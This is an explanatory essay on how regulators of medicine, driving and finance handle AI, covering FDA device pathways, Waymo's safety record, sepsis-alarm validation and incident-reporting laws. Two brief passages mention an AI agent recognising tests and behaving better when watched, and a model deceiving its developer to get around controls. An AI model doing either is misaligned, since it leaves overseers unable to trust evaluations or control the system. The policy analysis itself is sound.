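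### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The harms in these histories were local. The worst boiler disaster, aboard the steamboat *Sultana* in 1865, killed more than 1,800 people according to HSB, as the Hartford company is now called, but the rest of society could still investigate it and build better boilers. Many people died because learning was slow, but society could always keep learning. If an AI system caused a catastrophe large enough to destroy the institutions that would respond, society would not have the same chance to learn from it and try again.

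A boiler had no goals and couldn't behave better because an inspector was watching, but an AI agent can act on its own and may be able to recognise a test. If so, a clean inspection record would be weaker evidence of how the agent behaves in use.

Boilers also changed more slowly than AI does. The basic steamboat engine reached its mature form by the end of the 1830s, so a rule written in 1852 could stay relevant for years. AI companies replace their leading models within months, and a fault in one model can appear in millions of conversations at once. But corrections can spread just as quickly. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every user in a day, while a car standard reaches the whole fleet only as drivers replace their old cars.

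## What do regulators of medicine, driving and finance still have to settle?

General laws on AI models mostly cover what a developer must test and disclose. They leave open how well a system must do a particular job, because that differs from job to job. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake once in every thousand decisions. If it reads X-rays, it might do better than most radiologists. If it changes lanes on a motorway, it would be far worse than an ordinary driver, who changes lanes thousands of times a year and seldom crashes. For loan applications the rate might be acceptable, but the system could still be unlawful if most of the mistakes affected applicants of one race.

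The European Union's AI Act, a general law, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but someone still has to decide what level is appropriate for a sepsis alarm or a credit score.

### How the FDA authorises medical AI

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA has three main routes for authorising one. For a 510(k), the developer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. De Novo review is for devices with no such equivalent, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices.

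The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The software vendor IntuitionLabs counts 1,553 of these as having come through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval.

To get 510(k) clearance from the FDA, a device must resemble an older product, which is an awkward test for new technology. UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, received this clearance in December 2025. Its maker bills it as the first FDA-cleared medical software in which a language model talks to patients. According to the law firm Steptoe, the model only handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose from a plan set by the patient's doctor.

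The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc compares it with an older insulin system called d-Nav and classifies it under a regulation for lung-function calculators. The summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The agency relied on usability studies and software testing, and the document does not contain the words "language model".

This may be why UpDoc can advertise a language model even though a health department spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that no generative AI device has authorisation yet. Keeping the model away from the dose calculation removes the most obvious danger, but the model could still record a spoken blood sugar reading incorrectly and pass the wrong number to a reliable algorithm.

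### Getting changes approved in advance

Developers often need new authorisation for a significant change to a device, which suits a hip implant better than software that its maker updates every few weeks. The FDA therefore lets developers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their original application. The plan describes the changes the developer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect safety. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan with the application, the developer can make those changes without applying again (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025).

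UpDoc's plan covers newly approved insulins, extra languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, and new ways of entering data. Each updated version must pass every automated test, and its dosing logic must remain deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose.

A plan like this works only for changes the device maker can foresee. A device maker that builds on another firm's language model may know little about how the next version will behave differently. The FDA has asked for advice on how device makers should detect and respond to such updates, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models with it, which device makers could cite without seeing.

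The FDA took six years to go from a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, through an action plan in 2021, to its current guidance on change plans in August 2025. But it approved the first change plans in 2020, so some companies benefited long before the general policy existed.

### What a generative device would have to prove

The FDA restarted this process for generative AI on August 18, 2026, with another discussion paper, in which the agency asks 26 questions and makes no commitments. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

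The paper proposes rating each function by how independently the software acts, from supplying information to acting with no supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output would do. The agency has yet to decide how much evidence each combination of ratings requires, or how the ratings relate to the three existing risk classes for devices.

Generative AI medical devices are harder to test than older software because nobody can list everything a patient might type. The FDA is therefore considering an approach borrowed from medical training, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The software would first take the equivalent of a board exam, covering clinical knowledge, analysis, communication, safety and performance across different populations. It would then undergo some real-world testing, which at its lightest would use past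 patient records. A more demanding version is *shadow deployment*, in which the software runs in a real clinic but nobody acts on its answers.

Regulators have not yet decided the pass mark for medical software. The paper mentions two possible comparisons, with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. The choice could easily determine the result. If a panel would catch 95 of 100 cancers and a typical doctor 80, software that catches 88 would pass only the second test. Neither comparison fits a patient who has no doctor to see and whose realistic alternative may be no diagnosis.

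The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has endorsed this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Some of the proposed post-sale controls may also need new legal powers, which would mean waiting for Congress.

### When a general chatbot gives medical advice

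People can already get medical advice from general chatbots that no health regulator has reviewed. The law fits these products badly because it classifies a device by its intended use, and a general chatbot has no single intended use.

Two FDA guidance documents from January 2026 set out the main exemptions. The agency largely leaves alone low-risk general wellness products and software that advises clinicians who can independently check the advice, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates*. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients is a device by default, according to Team Consulting's *Regulation by design*. The same chatbot could fall into all three categories by suggesting a better bedtime, helping a doctor check a treatment plan and telling someone whether a mole looks dangerous.

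In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their health records. The company says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Two student writers argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that this disclaimer shouldn't settle whether the product is a medical device. They point out that the FDA can also consider a product's design and what the maker knows about how customers use it, and that OpenAI knows people ask its chatbots about their health.

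The law firm Mintz (2023) read the FDA's authority over ordinary chatbots more narrowly. In its view, a company falls outside that authority unless it somehow promotes or encourages using its chatbot for medical advice, even if it knows people do so.

The broader reading is awkward because it could also cover search engines, which people use to diagnose themselves too. It is more persuasive for ChatGPT Health than for an ordinary chatbot, because answers based on someone's own records look much more like a diagnosis than a web page does. For now the narrower reading prevails in practice, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots remain outside the FDA's purview. Anyone can therefore consult an unreviewed chatbot at home, while a company selling a similar tool openly as a diagnostic aid would need authorisation. Yet the FDA suggests in its own paper that tools for patients may need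 tighter controls than tools for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot mistakes, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports.

### Who may let an AI prescribe

The FDA regulates medical products, and the states license the people who practise medicine. An AI that prescribes drugs is a product doing a licensed person's job, so it's unclear whether the FDA or the states should have the final word. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements anyway for an automated refill programme, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. In October, the state let a second company's AI write initial prescriptions for acne.

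The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in the House in January 2025, would let an AI count as a prescriber only if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the technology. That would settle who decides, but the states and the FDA would still need to agree on how to divide the work, since state medical boards know how to judge a doctor's conduct and the FDA knows how to judge a device's test results. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers already question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

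### Driving: safer on average, but safe enough?

Google began its self-driving car project, now Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 but did not take passengers on California freeways until November 2025. By September 2026 it ran a commercial driverless service in 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). That month it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California, a record according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

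The best current safety comparison covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Sataua (2026) reports the company's own figures in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions there that the software keeps changing, so some of those miles were driven with older versions than the cars use now.

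The difference in injuries is large enough that modest errors in the comparison wouldn't reverse it, but 270 million miles are too few to support a similar conclusion about deaths. At the 2024 US average of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. Even if there were none, the 3/n rule would show only that the rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is barely better than the average.

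Growth can also make a safer service look more dangerous. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, although the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. A regulator who responds to the number of crashes would penalise the company for carrying more passengers.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. Another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. But similar incidents had led to a restriction in May, and the department found that Waymo's corrections had not stopped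 them.

A driverless car may be safer on freeways than a human driver on average and still make one kind of mistake that could kill a road crew. Regulators have to decide whether to allow a car with a known, repeated fault if its average safety record is good, or whether some faults should keep a car off the road regardless of the average. Reimer thinks driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people for their use to expand.

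### Who sets the standard for a driverless car

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, and states license drivers and decide who may use the roads. Driverless software does not fit neatly into this long-standing division because it is both part of the vehicle and its driver. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether driverless cars may operate, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates paid rides in them.

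The federal government does not require a driverless system to pass a test before it carries passengers. Many federal standards are also written for a human driver who needs pedals and mirrors. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop states from setting their own performance rules for automated vehicles, but the Senate never voted on it. State control has let cautious states wait while others gained experience. One state's rules can also affect service far outside it. Waymo responded to California's ban by pausing driverless freeway rides in every market, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

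Britain has chosen one national system. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A careful driver also would not enter a closed construction zone. Waymo's comparison with ordinary drivers therefore wouldn't show that its cars meet the British standard.

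The Act also gives a good indication of how long this kind of law takes. Britain's law commissions began their review in 2018 and reported in 2022, and Parliament passed the Act in 2024. The government planned to start small passenger pilots in spring 2026 and have the full system working in the second half of 2027. If that timetable holds, it will have taken about nine years to get from the first review to working rules.

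### Finance: checking models and explaining refusals

Banks had rules for mathematical models well before language models existed. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on *model risk*, the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The guidance called for people independent of a model's developers to check that its design made sense, monitor its performance and compare its predictions with actual outcomes.

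This works well for a model that predicts defaults, because the bank eventually learns who repaid. A language model that summarises an applicant's file makes no prediction to check, and a bank that rents the model from a supplier can't examine its design. In April 2026 the banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance but left generative and agentic AI out of the new version. They still have to decide what counts as adequate checking for those systems.

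Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that rejects an applicant must also give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A lender using a simple points system can report where the applicant lost the most points, but a more complex model's decision may not have a single correct list of reasons.

If a loan applicant falls 40 points short of approval, a higher income or a longer credit history might add nothing alone, while the two together would add 40 points. A method that changes one factor at a time would show no effect from either. Another common method, based on *Shapley values*, averages over every order in which the factors could change and gives each of them 20 points. Both methods describe the model accurately, but a bare list of reasons from either wouldn't tell the applicant that both factors have to change. Regulators could settle which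 kinds of explanation are acceptable, or require lenders to use models simple enough to avoid the problem, though these might be less accurate.

Checking each bank separately also misses the danger of many banks relying on the same few models. Suppose 100 banks use models that each have a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. On average, one bank a year has a failure, whether or not the banks share a model. If the models are different and fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If all 100 banks use one model, there is a 1% chance each year that they all fail together.

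The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, warned about such dependence in 2024. Since January 2025, European supervisors have been able to oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is AI models. Supervisors will have to decide when a model developer becomes as critical as a cloud provider. They will also have to decide what they could do about it, which is difficult because requiring every bank to use a different model would leave some with worse ones.

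### Why Europe postponed its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act regulates some of these uses in a single law. Developers of AI for uses it classes as high-risk must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. High-risk uses include credit scoring of individuals and AI built into products that need independent safety checks under other EU laws. In the Act as passed in 2024, those products include many medical devices. Cars remain mostly under the EU's separate vehicle-approval law.

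| High-risk AI | Original start date | Postponed start date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards were late. These standards turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into tests a company can carry out. Some countries had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the law, and businesses had lobbied for more time and lighter duties.

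Enforcing the duties on the original date would have left authorities without agreed tests, as the steamboat law of 1838 did. But the delay also makes people wrongly refused credit by an AI system wait another 16 months for these protections. The rules for listed uses will arrive more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed the Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT existed.

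### Can federal policy override state AI laws?

American states have legislated faster than Congress. In May 2026, the Petrie-Flom Center counted more than 200 AI statutes in 48 states, most of them narrow laws on transparency, consumer protection or child safety. AI companies complain that they can't easily build one product that complies with dozens of sets of rules. Supporters of the state laws reply that without them there would often be no rules at all.

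In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. That is harder because Congress has passed no general AI statute. Still, the threat of a lawsuit may discourage some states from passing or enforcing AI laws.

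A broad override from Congress would have to deal with the powers that states already hold over medicine, driving and finance. Utah's prescription waiver and California's freeway ban are both state decisions about AI, so if Congress cancelled state authority over AI without replacing it, it could remove both the permission and the ban. Congress could avoid this by overriding only state rules on how companies develop models, while leaving states to license the people or AI systems that do the work of a doctor or a driver. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether this narrower override should cover cases such as a state law requiring lenders to test their credit models for bias.

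### The cost of deciding too slowly or too fast

| Sector | Main open decisions | How long similar decisions took | Cost of deciding too slowly | Cost of deciding too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Which chatbots are devices; what a generative device must beat; who authorises AI prescribing | 6 years for US rules on approving changes in advance | Patients go without better tools or rely on unreviewed ones | Missed diagnoses and wrong drugs |
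| Driving | Whether a good average excuses a repeated fault; federal or state control | About 9 years for Britain's law | Deaths that safer cars would have prevented | One fault repeated across a whole fleet |
| Finance | How to check generative models; what counts as an explanation; limits on shared models | 15 years between versions of US model-risk guidance | Refusals of good borrowers whom older scores misjudge | Hidden discrimination, or many banks failing at once |

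If driverless cars did a tenth of American driving and had half as many deaths per mile as the cars they replaced, they would prevent nearly 2,000 of the country's roughly 39,000 road deaths a year. A regulator who held such cars back for a year without good reason would be responsible for those deaths, but nobody could tell who would have been saved. When a driverless car kills someone, the victim is known and the death makes the news, so officials have a stronger incentive to avoid approving a bad product than to avoid delaying a good one.

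Whether to wait depends heavily on how quickly a mistake could be undone. Let p be the probability that a new product is safer than what people use now, B the number of lives it would then save each year, H the number it would cost each year if it is more dangerous, and d the number of years before regulators could find the problem and withdraw it. If one more year of testing would settle the question, waiting is better only when:

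(1 − p) × H × d > p × B

Suppose a product has an 80% chance of being good (p = 0.8). A good product would save 1,000 lives during the wait for more evidence (B = 1,000), and a bad one would cause 2,000 deaths a year (H = 2,000). These numbers are invented, and p is usually the hardest to know. If regulators could withdraw a bad product within six months, releasing it now risks an expected 200 deaths, while waiting gives up an expected 800 saved lives. If withdrawal would take ten years, because hospitals had dismissed the staff who used to do the work, the expected deaths rise to 4,000 and waiting is better. A limited trial can therefore be sensible even when the evidence is thin, provided that someone would notice harm in time and has the power to stop the trial.

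Unclear rules can hold back good products, just as strict ones can. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises medical technology firms, told MedTech Dive that many are concentrating on administrative tools until the FDA explains what it will require, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents the companies that would have to comply, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework poorly calibrated in either direction could delay patients' access to useful tools. Those companies might be better off with a demanding standard they could plan around than with several more years of no standard.

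## How are AI systems checked once they are in use?

Releasing a product before the evidence is complete makes sense only if someone will notice when it does harm and can withdraw it. More testing before release reduces this need but can't remove it. People use products in ways that testers didn't think of. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor note that Google apparently never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures before releasing it. Hospitals and roads also change after testing, suppliers replace the model that testers examined, and some failures are so rare that they show up only among tens of thousands of users.

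### Epic's sepsis alarm

Epic, whose electronic records cover more than half of American patients, released a model in 2018 to warn hospitals of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

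A common measure of such a model is the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019, leaving out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. The AUC was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). It still raised an alert in 6,971 stays, so staff had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

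Doctors had often started treatment in time without the model's help. The model flagged only 183 stays in which a patient with sepsis had not received antibiotics promptly, or about one useful warning for every 38 patients flagged.

Narayanan and Kapoor blame the model's use of antibiotic prescriptions as an input, which they call "a feature from the future" and say would not be available in real use. Researchers at Michigan give a slightly different account, in which the prescription does reach the patient's record, but only once a doctor suspects sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a follow-up study of 77,000 patients that supports the Michigan account. When predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% for predictions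 made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, doesn't think Epic's analysis was wrong. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which doesn't help those doctors much. More testing with the same definitions would not have exposed the problem.

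Results also varied from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in earlier outside studies. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments in Texas, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

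A change in conditions can alter how often an unchanged model raises alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35% but daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, so the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The researchers did not measure accuracy, but even correct alerts took up the time of already overstretched staff.

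Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. They found it better than the first version at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. But the score at which it caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital can't safely copy another's alarm setting. Even at those scores, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

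### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the 95% limit is p ≈ 3/n, which is the 3/n rule. If the system fails once in the n cases, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and if it fails twice, to about 6.3/n.

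Utah's acne pilot shows how slowly evidence about AI systems in use builds up. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year trial of an AI that writes initial acne prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500 or so patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them afterwards, every day. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

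If the physicians find no failures among the first 100 patients, the failure rate is probably below 3%. If they also find none among the next 500, the rate is probably below 0.6%, which could still mean nearly 6,000 failures per million patients. Combining both groups, 600 patients in all, lowers the limit only to 0.5%.

That record may be good enough for acne cream, but it would be nowhere near good enough for a blood thinner. The app treats only adults, doesn't handle severe acne, and prescribes no oral medication, so most mistakes would probably lead to irritated skin or a wasted month.

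The 3/n rule also assumes that later patients will be like the early ones. People who sign up first for a prescribing app may be healthier than those who come later. A fault that affects only patients with one uncommon skin condition might never arise among 600 patients, then affect all such patients once the app is popular.

Fatal crashes are so rare that testing for them takes a very large number of miles. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same rule, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

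Measuring the death rate precisely would take much longer. To get within 20% of the true figure, researchers would need to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Safer cars would need to drive even further, because they would have fewer deaths per mile.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not gather this evidence before selling the cars. Waymo has since driven about 270 million miles without a human driver, much of that while carrying paying passengers. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving at the speed RAND assumed would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But if the company updates the software every month, no single version will drive that far.

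### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many people a fault can reach while evidence accumulates. It is more convincing if the regulator sets the pass mark in advance, as the Utah Department of Commerce did for Legion, another company in the state's programme, whose AI renews prescriptions. Physicians review the AI's first 250 decisions before anything reaches the pharmacy, and must agree with more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the decisions take effect, and must agree with more than 99%. The second stage therefore allows at most nine disagreements, and a system with a true disagreement rate of 1.5% would have only about a 7% chance of passing it.

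Early results from Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs in Utah, show why the definition of a failure matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. The figure rises to 97% when it includes renewals that only a second physician approved. But the second physician saw only cases in which the first had not approved the renewal, so the second review could only raise the score. A fair check would also give a second physician some of the renewals that the first approved. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, and the state has started an independent review.

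Doctronic's AI referred 28% of requests to a physician, and the physicians considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. The company says it can adjust the system to approve more requests. That could help patients, but the adjusted system would approve cases that the old one referred, and the earlier results provide little evidence of how well it would handle them.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started, and in April called for its immediate suspension. The state's AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board, and the office included board members in planning Nolla's pilot.

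Once physicians check only a sample, a rare fault can go unnoticed for months. Suppose an app serves 1,000 patients a week, one prescription in 1,000 is wrong, and physicians review 50 a week. They have about a 5% chance of seeing a wrong prescription in any week, so on average they will take 20 weeks to find one. By then, about 20 patients will have received a wrong prescription. Patients may notice sooner. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla checks in with its patients every week and sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes.

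### Reporting incidents

When an AI system fails in a strange way, a single hospital or police force may assume it was bad luck, but a regulator that receives reports from all of them can see whether the failure keeps happening. Companies rarely volunteer such reports, so several laws now require them.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Serious crashes with automated driving or driver assistance on | 5 days | Issued in 2021, narrowed in 2025 |
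| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | Starts with the postponed high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
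| California's frontier AI law | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, issued the crash-reporting order. The Department of Transportation says the order covers crashes in which the system was on at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. Companies must report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. For driverless systems, they must also report crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed.

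The order is five years old, but the approval it legally depends on seems to have lapsed in the first half of 2026. US agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information like this, and without it they generally can't penalise anyone for ignoring a request. Early in 2026, NHTSA asked to extend a "currently approved" collection. By May, in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, it was asking to reinstate a "previously approved" one.

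Critics also think companies report too little. *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, from the nonprofit product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version dropped some reports and did not meaningfully address under-reporting. Nobody has a good estimate of how many crashes are missing. One likely cause is that the five-day reporting deadline starts only when the company learns of the crash. A robotaxi operator monitors its fleet and usually finds out immediately, but a carmaker may never hear about a crash in a car it sold to a private owner. A company with good records could therefore look more dangerous than one with poor records. The order also doesn't require companies to report total miles driven, so the reports alone can't give a crash rate.

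Crash reports can miss dangerous behaviour. For example, a self-driving car that blocks an ambulance without touching it doesn't have to appear in them. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA said companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

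The EU's AI Act requires more than incident reports. The maker of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its life, following a written plan. Organisations that use the system must monitor it too, and tell the maker if something goes seriously wrong. Under these rules, a hospital using a tool like Epic's would have to watch for the kind of failure that Michigan's researchers found on their own initiative. The high-risk rules have been delayed, so there is no record yet of how well companies comply.

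California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents, which are rare events. The theft of a model or a loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that gave thousands of people bad medical advice would almost certainly not qualify. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and stay confidential, and the office's first public summary isn't due until 2027, so outsiders can't yet judge whether companies are reporting everything they should.

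Requiring a report only after an injury repeats a mistake from the age of steam, when British officials investigated a boiler explosion only if it had killed someone. Near misses are usually far more common than disasters and often have the same causes.

### Audits and recalls

An audit lets a regulator examine a company's evidence without waiting for an accident. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met all applicable federal standards. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the data and reasoning behind that certification, including how far the certification relied on Tesla's decision that some standards don't apply to such a car (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)).

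A software recall is usually an update that can reach every car within days, but someone still has to check that it worked. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. The company had already installed a correction by then. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

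This doesn't prove that the correction failed. Waymo's fleet grew over the following year, and people had more reason to report such incidents once they were in the news. A more useful figure is the percentage of stopped school buses the cars encounter that they pass illegally, before and after the update. Waymo's cars record what they encounter, so the company could probably calculate this, and a regulator could require it to.

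Nothing comparable took the first version of Epic's sepsis model out of use. Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic released a better version.

Some safeguards can work before anyone understands the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new limits such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too far, whatever the cause. A hospital could set its sepsis alarm to trigger a review whenever the share of patients setting off alerts doubles, without having to predict the cause, such as a pandemic.

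### Use that no institution approved

A doctor who types a patient's symptoms into a chatbot leaves almost no trace in any of these systems. The AI company has a record of the conversation and the hospital has a record of what happened to the patient, but neither has both. If the chatbot was wrong and the doctor followed its advice, the patient's record will show only a doctor's mistake.

Institutions may not know how common such use is. In its survey, the Census Bureau found more AI use when it asked firms about their workers' tasks than when it asked about the business itself.

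AI companies' studies of their own chat logs come closest to observing how AI systems are used after release. A company can count how many people ask about drug doses, measure how long conversations last, and identify uses that nobody planned. By measuring conversation length in a small early release, Microsoft might have learned that people were having much longer conversations with Sydney than its developers expected. But a doctor's question about a dose can look just like a worried parent's, and the logs almost never show whether the answer helped. The companies also choose which findings to publish.

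Hospitals could learn more by asking on incident forms whether anyone had consulted AI, though staff would answer honestly only if they didn't expect to be punished or sued for it. A hospital could also provide an approved chatbot that keeps records. Some doctors would still use other chatbots on their phones, but the hospital could compare the approved chatbot's advice with what happened to the patients.

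### What has to start again with each new model

Some of this work needs only upkeep once it is done. A legislature can decide once which agency receives incident reports and whether that agency can demand a company's data. Officials can write a reporting form that works for many generations of AI, and can arrange to collect data on miles driven as well as crashes. Upkeep can include renewing an order, as happened with the crash-reporting order.

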